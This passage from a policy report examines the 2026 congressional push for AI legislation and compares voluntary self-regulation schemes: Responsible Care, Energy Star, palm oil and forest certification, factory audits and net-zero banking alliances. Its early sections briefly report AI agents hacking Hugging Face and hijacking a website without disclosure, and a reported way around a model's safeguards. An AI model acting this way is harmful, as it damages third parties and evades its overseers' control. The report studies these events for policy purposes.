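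A rule that suits the company that proposed it may also protect the public. Legislators can reasonably treat a leading company's support as a reason to examine the details, but not as proof that the proposal is bad.

### What else moved Congress

New capabilities explain the timing of the first proposals better than abandoned pledges do. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented skill at hacking. The most noticeable change was among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing such risks. Trahan and Obernolte published the first draft of their bill about two months after the announcement. The draft also came a little over three months after the February revision, so timing alone can't rule out the revision as a cause, but officials talked about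 Mythos.

The government can move quickly when it believes there is an immediate danger, as its response to a problem with Anthropic's models shows. In June, within days of Fable's release, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that effectively forced both Fable and Mythos, a related model that was not publicly available, offline. It apparently acted because Amazon had reported a possible way around Fable's safeguards. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) describes a letter in which House members from both parties asked the department to explain its analysis and say whether Anthropic's models could do anything that other companies' models couldn't. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, there was no comparable government response.

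Incidents became more important over the summer, but they did not automatically produce action. In July, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Senator Josh Hawley later sent OpenAI 16 questions about it. By 4 September, it had emerged that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. That day, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that legislators were busy with other things and half of Congress was still on its summer break.

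Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, then resigned with a warning that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction, and the resignation got more attention than any broken pledge had. People with knowledge of the negotiations said it was the main motive for a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). This is the clearest statement of cause for any of the 2026 proposals, although the sources are anonymous. A few days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and override state laws. By October, a deal on the Thune and Klobuchar bill still appeared far off, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and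 Irwin, 2026).

Companies were lobbying for legislation at the same time. On 9 September OpenAI publicly called for mandatory national safety requirements and wrote to congressional offices urging them to "act now". Midterm elections were two months away, and Hashim and Irwin describe Democrats putting forward one proposal after another in the hope of controlling both houses. These influences strengthen one another, since politicians looking for an issue will find one more easily after a frightening incident and will face less resistance if companies are asking for rules. Nobody could separate their effects precisely. Still, sponsors and journalists have openly connected the bills with capabilities, incidents, elections or lobbying, but not with Anthropic's revision.

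### The administration asked for more promises

The White House responded to the events of 2026 mostly with more voluntary arrangements. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government had earlier tried to stop states from regulating advanced AI. After Mythos, President Trump signed an executive order that asked, but did not require, companies to give the government access to their models before release. In August the White House described a voluntary security framework to a handful of companies. It didn't publish the details, and more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked it to. In September companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord, and on 3 December the administration gave the companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

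The administration was still interested in voluntary agreements at this point, which suggests that abandoned pledges do not reliably lead to laws. Companies had already rewritten some of their promises, and the administration had Congress's attention and the companies' support for legislation. But a voluntary agreement was quicker to arrange, and the administration could change its terms without a vote. An agreement also let officials avoid settling the argument over state laws, a dispute that had already held up several bills.

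These commitments may be less voluntary than they look. A company that has seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's models offline has a strong reason to cooperate, even if no law requires it. German companies promised to cut emissions under similar pressure, but their government had told them the alternative was a tax. Beier and MacCarthy complain that the American administration's controls are secretive and improvised, and a company that can't predict what will bring a penalty may put its effort into pleasing officials instead of making its models safer.

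## How Responsible Care performed before and after outside checks

AI companies that hire outside auditors will be following the chemical industry, which ran Responsible Care without independent audits for more than a decade and then made them compulsory. Researchers have measured pollution and accidents before and after that change, so the program is a rare test of whether audits affect what companies do.

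### The rules of the first decade

Members of the American Chemistry Council had to adopt Responsible Care to stay in the association. They accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, in areas such as pollution, plant safety, transport and emergency planning with neighbors. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes specified practices but not results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper.

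Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. It relied on embarrassment and offers of help, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It held thousands of meetings a year where leading companies could find the laggards and press them to improve.

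King and Lenox explain why some scholars expected informal pressure, without sanctions, to be enough. Executives who meet regularly may come to share standards, dislike looking bad in front of one another, and learn methods that save money and reduce waste. Other scholars expected companies to join for the good name and do very little. After an accident, such a company could point to its membership as evidence that it had not been careless.

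Companies varied in how seriously they took Responsible Care. Nash describes interviews that researchers conducted in 1995 at 16 mid-sized member companies. Some did little more than write down what they already did, and others used the program mainly for publicity. A third group involved its designers and marketing staff in the program, and the most committed companies spoke of a "whole new way of thinking". Nearly all had become more active in their local communities, and all 16 had begun auditing the carriers that transported their chemicals. The program seems to have changed how companies dealt with outsiders more reliably than how they ran their own plants.

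### Comparing members with other chemical companies

Since 1987, American plants above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the EPA. King and Lenox used the 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical companies. Only 130 of these companies were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

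Total emissions would make a poor comparison, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others and big plants naturally emit more. King and Lenox adjusted for both:

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of the accidental spill that a plant must report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
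2. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size. For each branch of the industry in each year, they fitted the formula E* = a + bs + cs², where E* is predicted emissions and s is the plant's size, based on its number of employees.
3. They subtracted predicted emissions from actual emissions and put the result on a common scale. A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its size and branch would suggest.
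4. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Suppose the formula predicts 1,000 units of emissions for a plant that emits 1,300. The next year, similar plants are cleaner, so the formula predicts 900, and the plant emits 1,250. Its emissions have fallen, but they are now 350 units above the prediction instead of 300, so the plant has performed worse relative to similar plants.

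Companies were more likely to be members if their plants were dirtier than their peers' or if they were in dirtier branches of the industry. Economists call this adverse selection, where an arrangement attracts the participants most likely to damage it. But dirtier companies may also have joined because they had the most to learn. King and Lenox found no sign that the membership was getting worse over time as dirty companies rushed to join or clean ones left.

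Members then improved more slowly than non-members relative to their peers, as one would expect if some were free riding on the efforts of others. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the estimate still suggested that members improved more slowly, but it was no longer statistically significant. That estimate relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, which provided little data. The evidence that the program failed to speed up improvement is stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement.

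The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Reductions sped up after 1990, mainly among non-members, while members continued at about their earlier rate. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also suggest that members may have counted their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were and their later progress look slower.

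### Correcting for which companies join

A company that expects difficulty cutting its pollution may join a program to get help. Its slow progress afterward would then be due to that difficulty rather than the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the two effects with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but don't directly affect pollution at the plant under study.

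Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the characteristics of a company's other plants to separate the program's effect on a plant from the plant's existing problems. In their example, Dow faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Because Dow has to make that improvement anyway, joining Responsible Care costs it less, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant too. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly reduce pollution in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant's emissions change relative to those of similar plants, the program is a more likely cause than the plant's existing problems. The method would fail if Dow's engineers copied the New Jersey improvements in Louisiana, and the researchers ran statistical tests for that.

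The 2013 version of the study uses data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies. It estimates that Responsible Care membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

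The size of this effect depends heavily on the method. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. It found an increase of 7 to 9% in some versions of the analysis and no significant change in others. The draft also reports that air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants in the 1990s and by only 2.6% at other plants. The harmful effect appears only after the corrections, and a simple comparison of the two groups would suggest that the program succeeded. Neither version of the paper found that the program reduced pollution on average, but 15.9% is not a precise measure of the harm.

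Membership could plausibly increase pollution by relieving companies of pressure to reduce it. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that workplace-safety inspectors made fewer planned visits (those not triggered by an accident or complaint) to members than to other companies. The relief was limited, because members' overall chance of an inspection was not lower, but members of the EPA's 33/50 program received similar relief.

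### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a much more favorable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. Using instrumental variables, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate was only 0.66. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

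The program may have reduced accidents but not pollution because accidents threatened the industry's shared reputation. Explosions are reported on the evening news, while a plant's routine emissions appear in a government database that few people read. King and Lenox similarly argue that overfishing hurts the fishermen themselves, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging its reputation.

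Barnett and King found that an accident at one company did less harm to other companies' share prices after Responsible Care began. If members were having fewer accidents, investors had some reason to react less strongly.

### The move to outside certification

The association tightened its oversight in stages. According to Nash, in 1994 it began offering members an optional review. A consultant led a team of industry managers and at least one local resident around the company. The team checked whether the company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the team's report and decided who could read it. By July 2000 about half of the members had gone through a review. The association had also started ranking its 191 members on parts of their performance, but showed the ranking only to them.

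In 2002 the association's board made certification by independent auditors compulsory. Debra Phillips, who managed Responsible Care there, gave the reasons four years later. Regulation had caught up with the program, so the share of its requirements that went beyond the law had fallen from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002. Performance had leveled off in some areas. Few outsiders recognized or supported the program, and some were calling for independent oversight. Customers were also applying pressure. Nash reports that in 1999 Ford and General Motors told their main suppliers to get certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and that Ford doubted whether the association's own reviews were as good.

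Phillips describes a heated argument among the members. Some feared that audits would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork. Others said nobody had shown that management systems improved performance, or objected to paying for another audit during an economic downturn. Most members nevertheless supported the change. Bulk Transporter's *ACC board authorizes Responsible Care changes* reports that the new rules would also let the public see each company's performance every year, where previously it could see very little.

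Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. An early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explains that auditors certify that a company has a system for setting environmental goals, measuring progress and correcting failures. The standard does not set an acceptable level of pollution, so an auditor can pass a company that sets modest goals and meets them.

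### Whether certification changed conduct

Two studies have tested the reform by comparing how members' plants and other chemical plants changed after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

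Certification may still have had some effect despite these results. Members knew from 2002 that audits were coming, so any that prepared early would have improved before the date from which the studies measure certification's effect. About half had already been through a voluntary review, so certification was a smaller change for them. But if certification had transformed the industry, the effect should have shown up in at least one of the studies. In the 2013 draft, emissions fell at both members' and non-members' plants, and members' emissions stayed higher throughout.

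Certification under ISO 14001, on which the association partly modeled its own, has a better record. In two careful studies, certified plants cut their pollution more than uncertified ones, though another study found no link between certification and emissions. Plants usually choose ISO 14001 for themselves or because a customer wants it, while Responsible Care members had to be certified to stay in the association. Perhaps a reluctant company can satisfy an auditor without changing much else.

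Potoski and Prakash's theory offers another explanation. They describe three "swords" for enforcing a voluntary program: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. The reform gave Responsible Care the first two, but it's not clear that it added a credible sanction.

### Who lost their membership

In 2012, after the Chicago Tribune accused makers of flame retardants of misrepresenting the science on their products, 21 legislators from ten states asked the American association to expel three of the companies or account for their actions, according to Painting & Coating Industry's *State Legislators Speak Out on Chemical Industry Tactics* (2012). The association replied that the companies had "great confidence in their chemistries" and would publish existing safety information.

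The association's president also said that it did not lobby state legislatures on flame retardants for its members. Safer States, a campaign group with its own interest in the dispute, responded in *The chemical industry can't be straight with us* that one of the association's spokesmen had publicly called a proposed ban in Washington State premature. Still, an association that exists partly to defend its members' products would be poorly placed to judge them.

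Other associations have been stricter. The Canadian association introduced external verification in 1994 and, according to Moffet and colleagues, asked one member to leave because it wasn't doing the required public outreach. The American association of chemical distributors, which buy chemicals from manufacturers and deliver them, went further. Nash reports that it ended the memberships of three companies in 1995 for refusing an outside review of their policies, and later those of nine companies that refused on-site audits. It did not publish their names.

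Distributors had commercial reasons to accept a single compulsory audit. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, so a distributor with several suppliers would otherwise face several different audits. A distributor that failed could also lose its suppliers. The manufacturers' association had no similar threat to use against its own members until large customers like Ford began asking for certificates.

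### What the public thought

The association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), collected polls on its own reputation. CMA's *Expanded Public Outreach Program on Responsible Care* (1990), a paper that its board approved in November of that year, includes these:

| Opinion of the chemical industry | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavorable, in one pollster's series | 40% in 1979 | 58% in 1989 |
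| Favorable, in a series by the company Du Pont | 56% in 1965 | 14% in 1989 |
| Government regulates it too little | 57% in 1980 | 68% in 1988 |
| It is essential | 49% in 1980 | 38% in 1988 |

By October 1990, a year after the program began, 74% of respondents thought the industry was under-regulated. Different pollsters produced the 1988 and 1990 figures, so part of the rise may not be real, but nothing suggests that the launch reassured people. Other surveys in 1990 put the industry's approval at 25% or 28%. In the survey that Gunningham (1994) cites in *Policing Pollution*, only the tobacco industry did worse.

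The board paper lists "a slowing in public desire for regulation" among the results to be measured. The association planned to spend about $10 million a year on outreach. CMA's *Report on May Regional Executive Contact Meetings on Expanded Public Outreach* records that some members wondered whether to wait for better performance before advertising. Most wanted to start at once while continuing to improve. They were probably right that silence would look arrogant, but starting at once meant that the public heard about the commitment years before anyone could check the results.

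Evidence on later opinion is thinner and doesn't show much of a recovery. In 1998 John Ehrenfeld, who had evaluated the program with Nash, told an audience that the industry still rated "down there with the tobacco industry", according to MIT News. Phillips concedes in an account of the 2002 reform that outsiders gave the program little support. In Europe, which has its own versions of Responsible Care, Process Engineering's *Chemical reputation improves* reported that opinion improved slightly in the early 2000s while calls for tougher regulation increased.

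### The industry's reply to its critics

The association had invited the public to check on it with the slogan "Don't trust us, track us". For *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998), PIRG, a network of campaign groups, telephoned 187 of the members' plants in 25 states with seven basic questions. At 72 plants (39%), callers could not reach anyone who would answer. Members had promised to answer questions from the public, though failing to do so is not evidence of pollution.

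The industry has mostly replied with safety figures. The association reported in EHS Today's *Responsible Care Companies Experience Improvement in Health and Safety* that its members' employee safety had improved by 42% since 1993, and it credited the program. More recently, it has described its members as three times safer than other chemical companies, according to 3E, a company that helps businesses comply with chemical rules. Neither figure accounts for which companies join. Members tend to be larger than other companies, and large companies may have better safety staff whether or not they join. The accident study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran corrects for this and supports the industry for the years before 2002, so it is better evidence for the industry's case than the industry's own figures.

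### The nuclear industry's institute

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit every plant, and it shares its assessments with the operators' chief executives, so each can see whose plants are doing badly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can order a plant to close. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then made its own inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

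The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the combination of peer pressure and regulation matters. The institute had inspected the plant for years and privately criticized its management, but too little changed. On 31 March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The idle reactors were losing money, and the owner could no longer ignore its peers. Early in 1988 the institute sharply criticized the company's senior management. The company's president and chairman left soon afterward, and the plant began to restart in 1989.

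The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose research King and Lenox cite, judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His judgment is hard to test the way economists tested Responsible Care because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note, when nearly every company in an industry joins at the same time, there are no outsiders for comparison.

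The nuclear industry also had advantages that other industries would find hard to copy. It had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to one that spent less, a protection chemical companies didn't have. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and don't compete with it.

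### Why the program survived

Responsible Care is still running. The American Chemistry Council approved new members in June 2026 (American Chemistry Council, 2026). In February 2026, its Canadian counterpart agreed to adopt its certification system, according to Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026). Independent auditors now visit nearly 1,200 American plants.

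The association behind Responsible Care had 191 members in 2000 and a little over 120 in 2006, though those that remained had about 90% of the country's chemical production capacity. Mergers may account for some of the fall. A separate association of smaller manufacturers had used the program under license for 15 years, but let the license expire in 2004. PharmTech's *SOCMA Launches ChemStewards Program* quotes that association's president as saying that it wanted a program better suited to small companies. Its replacement program also required outside checks, so it did not leave simply to escape the auditors.

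Most large companies had little reason to leave. Membership reassured their investors and brought somewhat fewer planned inspections, and neither benefit depended on cutting pollution. The EPA also accepted the new certificate as meeting some of the entry requirements for Performance Track, the program it later closed. The public had the most reason to be disappointed, but it could not end Responsible Care and mostly did not know how members' emissions compared with other companies'.

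A voluntary program can therefore last for decades without keeping its main promises, as long as it benefits people other than those it was meant to protect. The poor record on pollution came to light only because a law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. King and Lenox thought a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries.

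## Which certification schemes and alliances outlasted defections

The age of a program is weak evidence that it works, as Responsible Care's record on pollution suggests. When people say that a scheme "survived" a scandal or a defection, they may mean any of four things:

- It still operates, by issuing certificates or setting rules.
- Its members have stayed, or new ones have replaced those that left.
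- Somebody whom the members don't control still checks their conduct.
- Outsiders still rely on it, for example by dropping a supplier that loses its certificate.

A scheme can pass some of these tests and fail others. The organization that certified the discredited rainforest credits kept operating after the price of its credits fell by more than a third.

Only two of the five cases here began with a defection in the strict sense, one by the palm oil producer IOI and the other by the banks that left their climate alliance. In the other three, investigators exposed a weak check, a campaign group walked out, and a certified factory burned down. All five gave outsiders a reason to stop trusting a voluntary scheme, as a broken pledge does.

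### Energy Star after the fake products

In 2010, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, got Energy Star labels for fake products. They got one computer monitor approved within 30 minutes of applying. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) explains that manufacturers mostly certified their own products. Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 fakes. The check worked in two of those cases because the program required verification by a particular firm it had chosen. In another, the investigators got past the check by declaring that their product met a safety standard for ozone.

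Those numbers are tiny, but the same people tested both kinds of check in the same program at the same time. That makes the comparison fairer than most comparisons of audits across industries.

People relied on the label anyway. Real companies contacted two of the fake manufacturers about buying their products. In 2007, the inspector general of the EPA, which ran the program with the Energy Department, found no evidence that self-certification worked. Three years later, most products were still self-certified. Officials told GAO that they tested products already on sale and that competitors reported one another. GAO had not examined those safeguards, but the official testing can't have covered many products, because EPA had tested 172 models by 2007 and more than 40,000 carried the label by 2009.

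ENERGY STAR's key rule change was the switch to outside testing and certification on 1 January 2011. From then on, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Products New Program Requirements*, manufacturers could no longer submit new products to the agency themselves.

Certifiers also test products that are already on sale. EPA's *Verification Testing of Products* sets a minimum of 5% to 20% of products, depending on the category. The brand owner pays for the test but doesn't choose what the certifier tests. EPA's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities* lets the agency nominate up to half of the products, and the certifier picks the rest at random. The certifier must report any failure within two business days. A model that fails loses the label, and its name goes on a public list.

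Compliance was about the same in 2023 as in 2012. In 2012 EPA disqualified 87 models, and Contracting Business' *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013) gives an overall compliance rate of 93%. In 2023, according to EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products*, certifiers tested more than 1,200 products and disqualified 74, a compliance rate of 94%. Without a comparable figure from before 2011, nobody can say how much certification improved the products. The rate may understate compliance, since EPA presumably nominates products it has doubts about. Light bulbs failed so often that EPA put some of their makers under closer supervision.

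Compulsory certification doesn't seem to have driven manufacturers away. EPA counted more than 40,000 certified products at the end of 2012, about as many as had carried the label before the reform. Because these figures are rounded and the range of product types had grown, some departures could have gone unnoticed, but not a mass exit.

Public recognition held up too. In 2007, 74% of households recognized the label when they saw it. That share was 87% in both 2012 and 2013, according to EPA's *National Awareness of ENERGY STAR for 2013*, and 89% in 2022, according to EPA's *National Awareness of ENERGY STAR for 2022*. But people can recognize a label without trusting it, so its influence on what they buy is a better measure. Among households that had knowingly bought a labeled product, the share who said the label had influenced them "very much" or "somewhat" fell from 70% in 2013 to 57%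 in 2022. The decline began in 2015, five years after GAO's investigation, so the fake products probably didn't cause it. The share of all households that knowingly bought a labeled product hardly changed, from 43% in 2013 to 45% in 2022.

When the Trump administration tried to end Energy Star in 2025, supporters had more to defend than the program's credibility, because federal agencies must buy labeled products in many categories and states and utilities have tied rebates to the label. More than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, local governments and advocacy groups signed a letter asking the administration to keep the program, according to Connecticut Public's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026). Congress then set aside just over $33 million for it. The House passed the budget package 397 to 28, but Energy Star was a small part of the package,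 so few of those votes were about the program.

The program came out of this with money but fewer staff, and certification of new products has slowed. In March 2026 the two agencies agreed that the Energy Department would take the lead, according to ASME's *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins* (2026). They had finalized the transition plan by early September (Freedman, 2026, *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*). Energy Star passes all four tests of survival. It still exists because of its supporters in Congress and the building trades, though outside certification is probably why the label still deserves its reputation.

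### Palm oil buyers and the suspension of IOI

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) certifies palm oil growers against a standard that prohibits illegal forest clearing, among other things. In April 2015 the consultancy Aidenvironment complained about IOI, a large Malaysian producer. A panel found that IOI had breached two of the standard's principles, according to RSPO (2016). One requires members to obey the law, and the other covers how they develop new plantations. While the panel was investigating, IOI appeared to be digging new drainage canals on one of the sites in question, CHEManager (2016) reported.

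The RSPO's suspension of IOI Group's certification took effect on 1 April 2016, a year after the complaint (RSPO, *Suspension of IOI Group's Certification*, 2016). Unilever canceled its contract with IOI immediately. Nine other large buyers, including Mars, Kellogg, Nestlé and Procter & Gamble, reportedly cut ties within two weeks. IOI sued the RSPO in May and dropped the suit a month later, after campaigners called for a boycott, according to Eco-Business' *Green groups slam RSPO restoration of IOI's certification*.

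The RSPO had no power to make anyone stop buying from IOI. Customers imposed that penalty themselves after the RSPO publicly suspended IOI's certificate, because companies that had promised their own customers sustainable palm oil could hardly keep buying from a suspended supplier.

The RSPO lifted the suspension on 8 August, after little more than four months. Greenpeace (2016) reported that the complaints panel had decided this by a narrow majority, and objected that IOI had published neither a credible policy against deforestation nor a schedule for meeting its customers' requirements. RSPO (2016) later acknowledged that the violations were grave and said that it had acted on IOI's initial progress, which consisted of adopting a plan to correct them. The panel had said from the start that it wanted IOI to carry out a plan quickly so that it could lift the suspension. That is a reasonable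 aim for a body that wants to reform its members rather than lose them, but it also gave the panel a reason to accept a promise instead of results.

Many buyers didn't accept the reinstatement. A week later, *Palm oil buyers hold off mending ties with Malaysia plantation giant* (Reuters, 2016) reported that leading customers Mars, Kellogg, Hershey's, Johnson & Johnson and Reckitt Benckiser had no immediate plans to return. Nestlé wanted independent experts to verify improvements on the ground first, and the trader Cargill kept its own suspension in place.

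Buyers relied on the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) when it punished a member, but stopped when it forgave one. I think this was sensible rather than inconsistent.

An organization that depends on its members has more reason to be lenient with them than to be needlessly harsh, so a suspension is better evidence about a company than a reinstatement.

The RSPO still certifies growers, and the IOI case is good evidence that its certificates mattered to buyers. The case is weaker evidence about conduct on the plantations, because an outside consultancy brought the violations to the panel, which suggests that routine audits had missed them or had not led to action.

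### The Forest Stewardship Council without one of its founders

Greenpeace helped found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), but on 26 March 2018 Greenpeace International (2018) announced that it would not renew its membership. Greenpeace USA (2018) gave "uneven implementation across geographies" as part of the reason. Greenpeace no longer believed that the FSC label meant the same thing in every country. When a campaign group leaves, unlike a company, the scheme loses a critic whose presence had reassured other people.

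The break was only partial. Greenpeace USA and Greenpeace Canada stayed members, and Greenpeace Canada (2018) still thought certification could help protect woodland caribou and the rights of Indigenous peoples. In its reply, FSC (2018) noted that Greenpeace was leaving the decision to its national offices. Greenpeace also continued to recommend the label. According to the trade magazine TTJ (2018), it told companies to use less new wood and, where they needed some, to choose 100% FSC wood and do further checks themselves.

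Greenpeace left the scheme but still told people to buy products with its label, which is strong evidence that outsiders rely on the scheme. It is much weaker evidence that the scheme protects forests, since Greenpeace may have thought the other labels were worse. A Greenpeace spokesman called timber certification a "helpful but insufficient tool".

Greenpeace wanted certification schemes to publish maps of the forests they covered, along with the assessors' reports. Buyers could then judge each forest separately, rather than judging a well-run Canadian forest and a badly run one elsewhere by the reputation they share under the same logo.

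TTJ reported that the Greenpeace offices that stayed in the FSC were in countries with stronger governance. Certification may therefore work best where the law is already fairly effective and buyers have the least need for a substitute. The FSC passes the tests of operation and reliance, and its auditors visit annually, but Greenpeace complained that the results of such visits varied from place to place.

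### A certified factory in Karachi and a contract in Bangladesh

On 20 August 2012 the Italian certification company RINA issued a certificate to Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under a labor standard called SA8000. On 11 September a fire there killed nearly 300 workers. Social Accountability International, which owns the standard, gives both dates in its *Q & A* (2012). SA8000 covers nine areas, including health and safety, but many victims died behind locked exits, according to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*.

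The factory nominally had outside verification, but RINA had left the audit to a subcontractor. One worker told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labor rights group, that managers put up fire extinguishers only when auditors were coming. If that is true, more frequent audits would have helped only if they were unannounced. Responsibility was also divided among four organizations. The subcontractor inspected the factory, RINA certified it, another body accredited RINA, and Social Accountability International, which got much of its money from corporations, set the standard.

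Most of the pressure after the fire came from outside the scheme. Campaigners pursued the German retailer KiK, which had bought from the factory, for four years before it reached an agreement with them. On the sixth anniversary of the fire, they filed a complaint against RINA under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Justice for the Ali Enterprises victims*. That procedure can lead to criticism of a company but not to an order to pay. The SA8000 standard survived in the sense that it is still in use, though the fire may have damaged its credibility.

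Seven months after the fire, in April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The brands signed voluntarily, but they could not change the terms on their own afterward.

Under the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, brands paid jointly for factory inspections, so the engineers did not depend on the factories they inspected. The Accord published the engineers' reports, and a factory that refused to make repairs lost its orders from every brand that had signed. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it failed to meet its obligations, and in 2016 they brought cases against two brands, both of which settled. More than 200 companies signed, and the inspections covered about 1,600 factories.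 By 2018 the factories had fixed more than four fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections.

The binding contract doesn't fully explain the Accord's results. Rana Plaza had frightened the whole industry, and a separate North American retailers' program with weaker obligations also reported that its factories had fixed most of their hazards. Still, the Accord's verification was better than the Karachi audit's. The Accord also lasted, as later agreements continued its work and the brands and unions extended it to Pakistan in 2023.

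### The banks that left

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021, asked banks to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. At its peak, it had nearly 150 members holding more than 40% of the world's banking assets (Mexico Business News, *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down*, 2025). Large American banks began leaving in December 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Canadian banks followed, and then others. Some US lawmakers had alleged that membership breached antitrust law (Insurance Journal, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*, 2025).

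The Net-Zero Banking Alliance tried to keep its remaining members by loosening its requirements. In April 2025 it gave banks more flexibility in setting their targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). It also stopped requiring every member to aim to limit warming to 1.5°C. Banks kept leaving, and in August the alliance paused its work and asked members to vote on replacing membership with published guidance. In a statement published by UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that hosted it, the alliance still encouraged banks to stand by their net-zero commitments. On 3 October it announced that members had approved the change, and it closed.

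Looser rules were a poor remedy for this problem. A bank will stay in an alliance while the benefits of membership outweigh the burden of complying plus the legal and political risk. Easing the targets reduced the burden, but the departing banks were mainly worried about the risk, which came from membership itself. It probably also made membership less valuable to any bank that had joined to show it was serious.

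Some banks left the alliance but kept their pledges. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reported that Wells Fargo had abandoned its net-zero goals but that the other five major US banks had kept theirs. In Singapore, all three local members continued with their plans, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025). The Sierra Club, which campaigns against fossil fuels, considers the American targets too weak and points out that banks kept financing fossil fuel projects throughout. If so, the alliance's closure may have changed lending very little, because the alliance had little effect on it in the first place.

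The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a sister organization of the banks' alliance, outlasted it by giving up its net-zero commitment. The initiative suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after its largest member, BlackRock, left. In October it announced that it would no longer ask members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

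### The features side by side

| Program | Coverage | Who pays the assessor | Outside verification | Sanction | Legal backstop | Reason to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Star since 2011 | Over 40,000 products | Brand owner | Laboratory test, then sampling | Loss of label, public listing | Government owns the label | Sales, rebates, federal purchasing |
| Palm oil roundtable | About a fifth of world palm oil | Producer | Audits and outside complaints | Suspension | None for its own standard | Large Western buyers |
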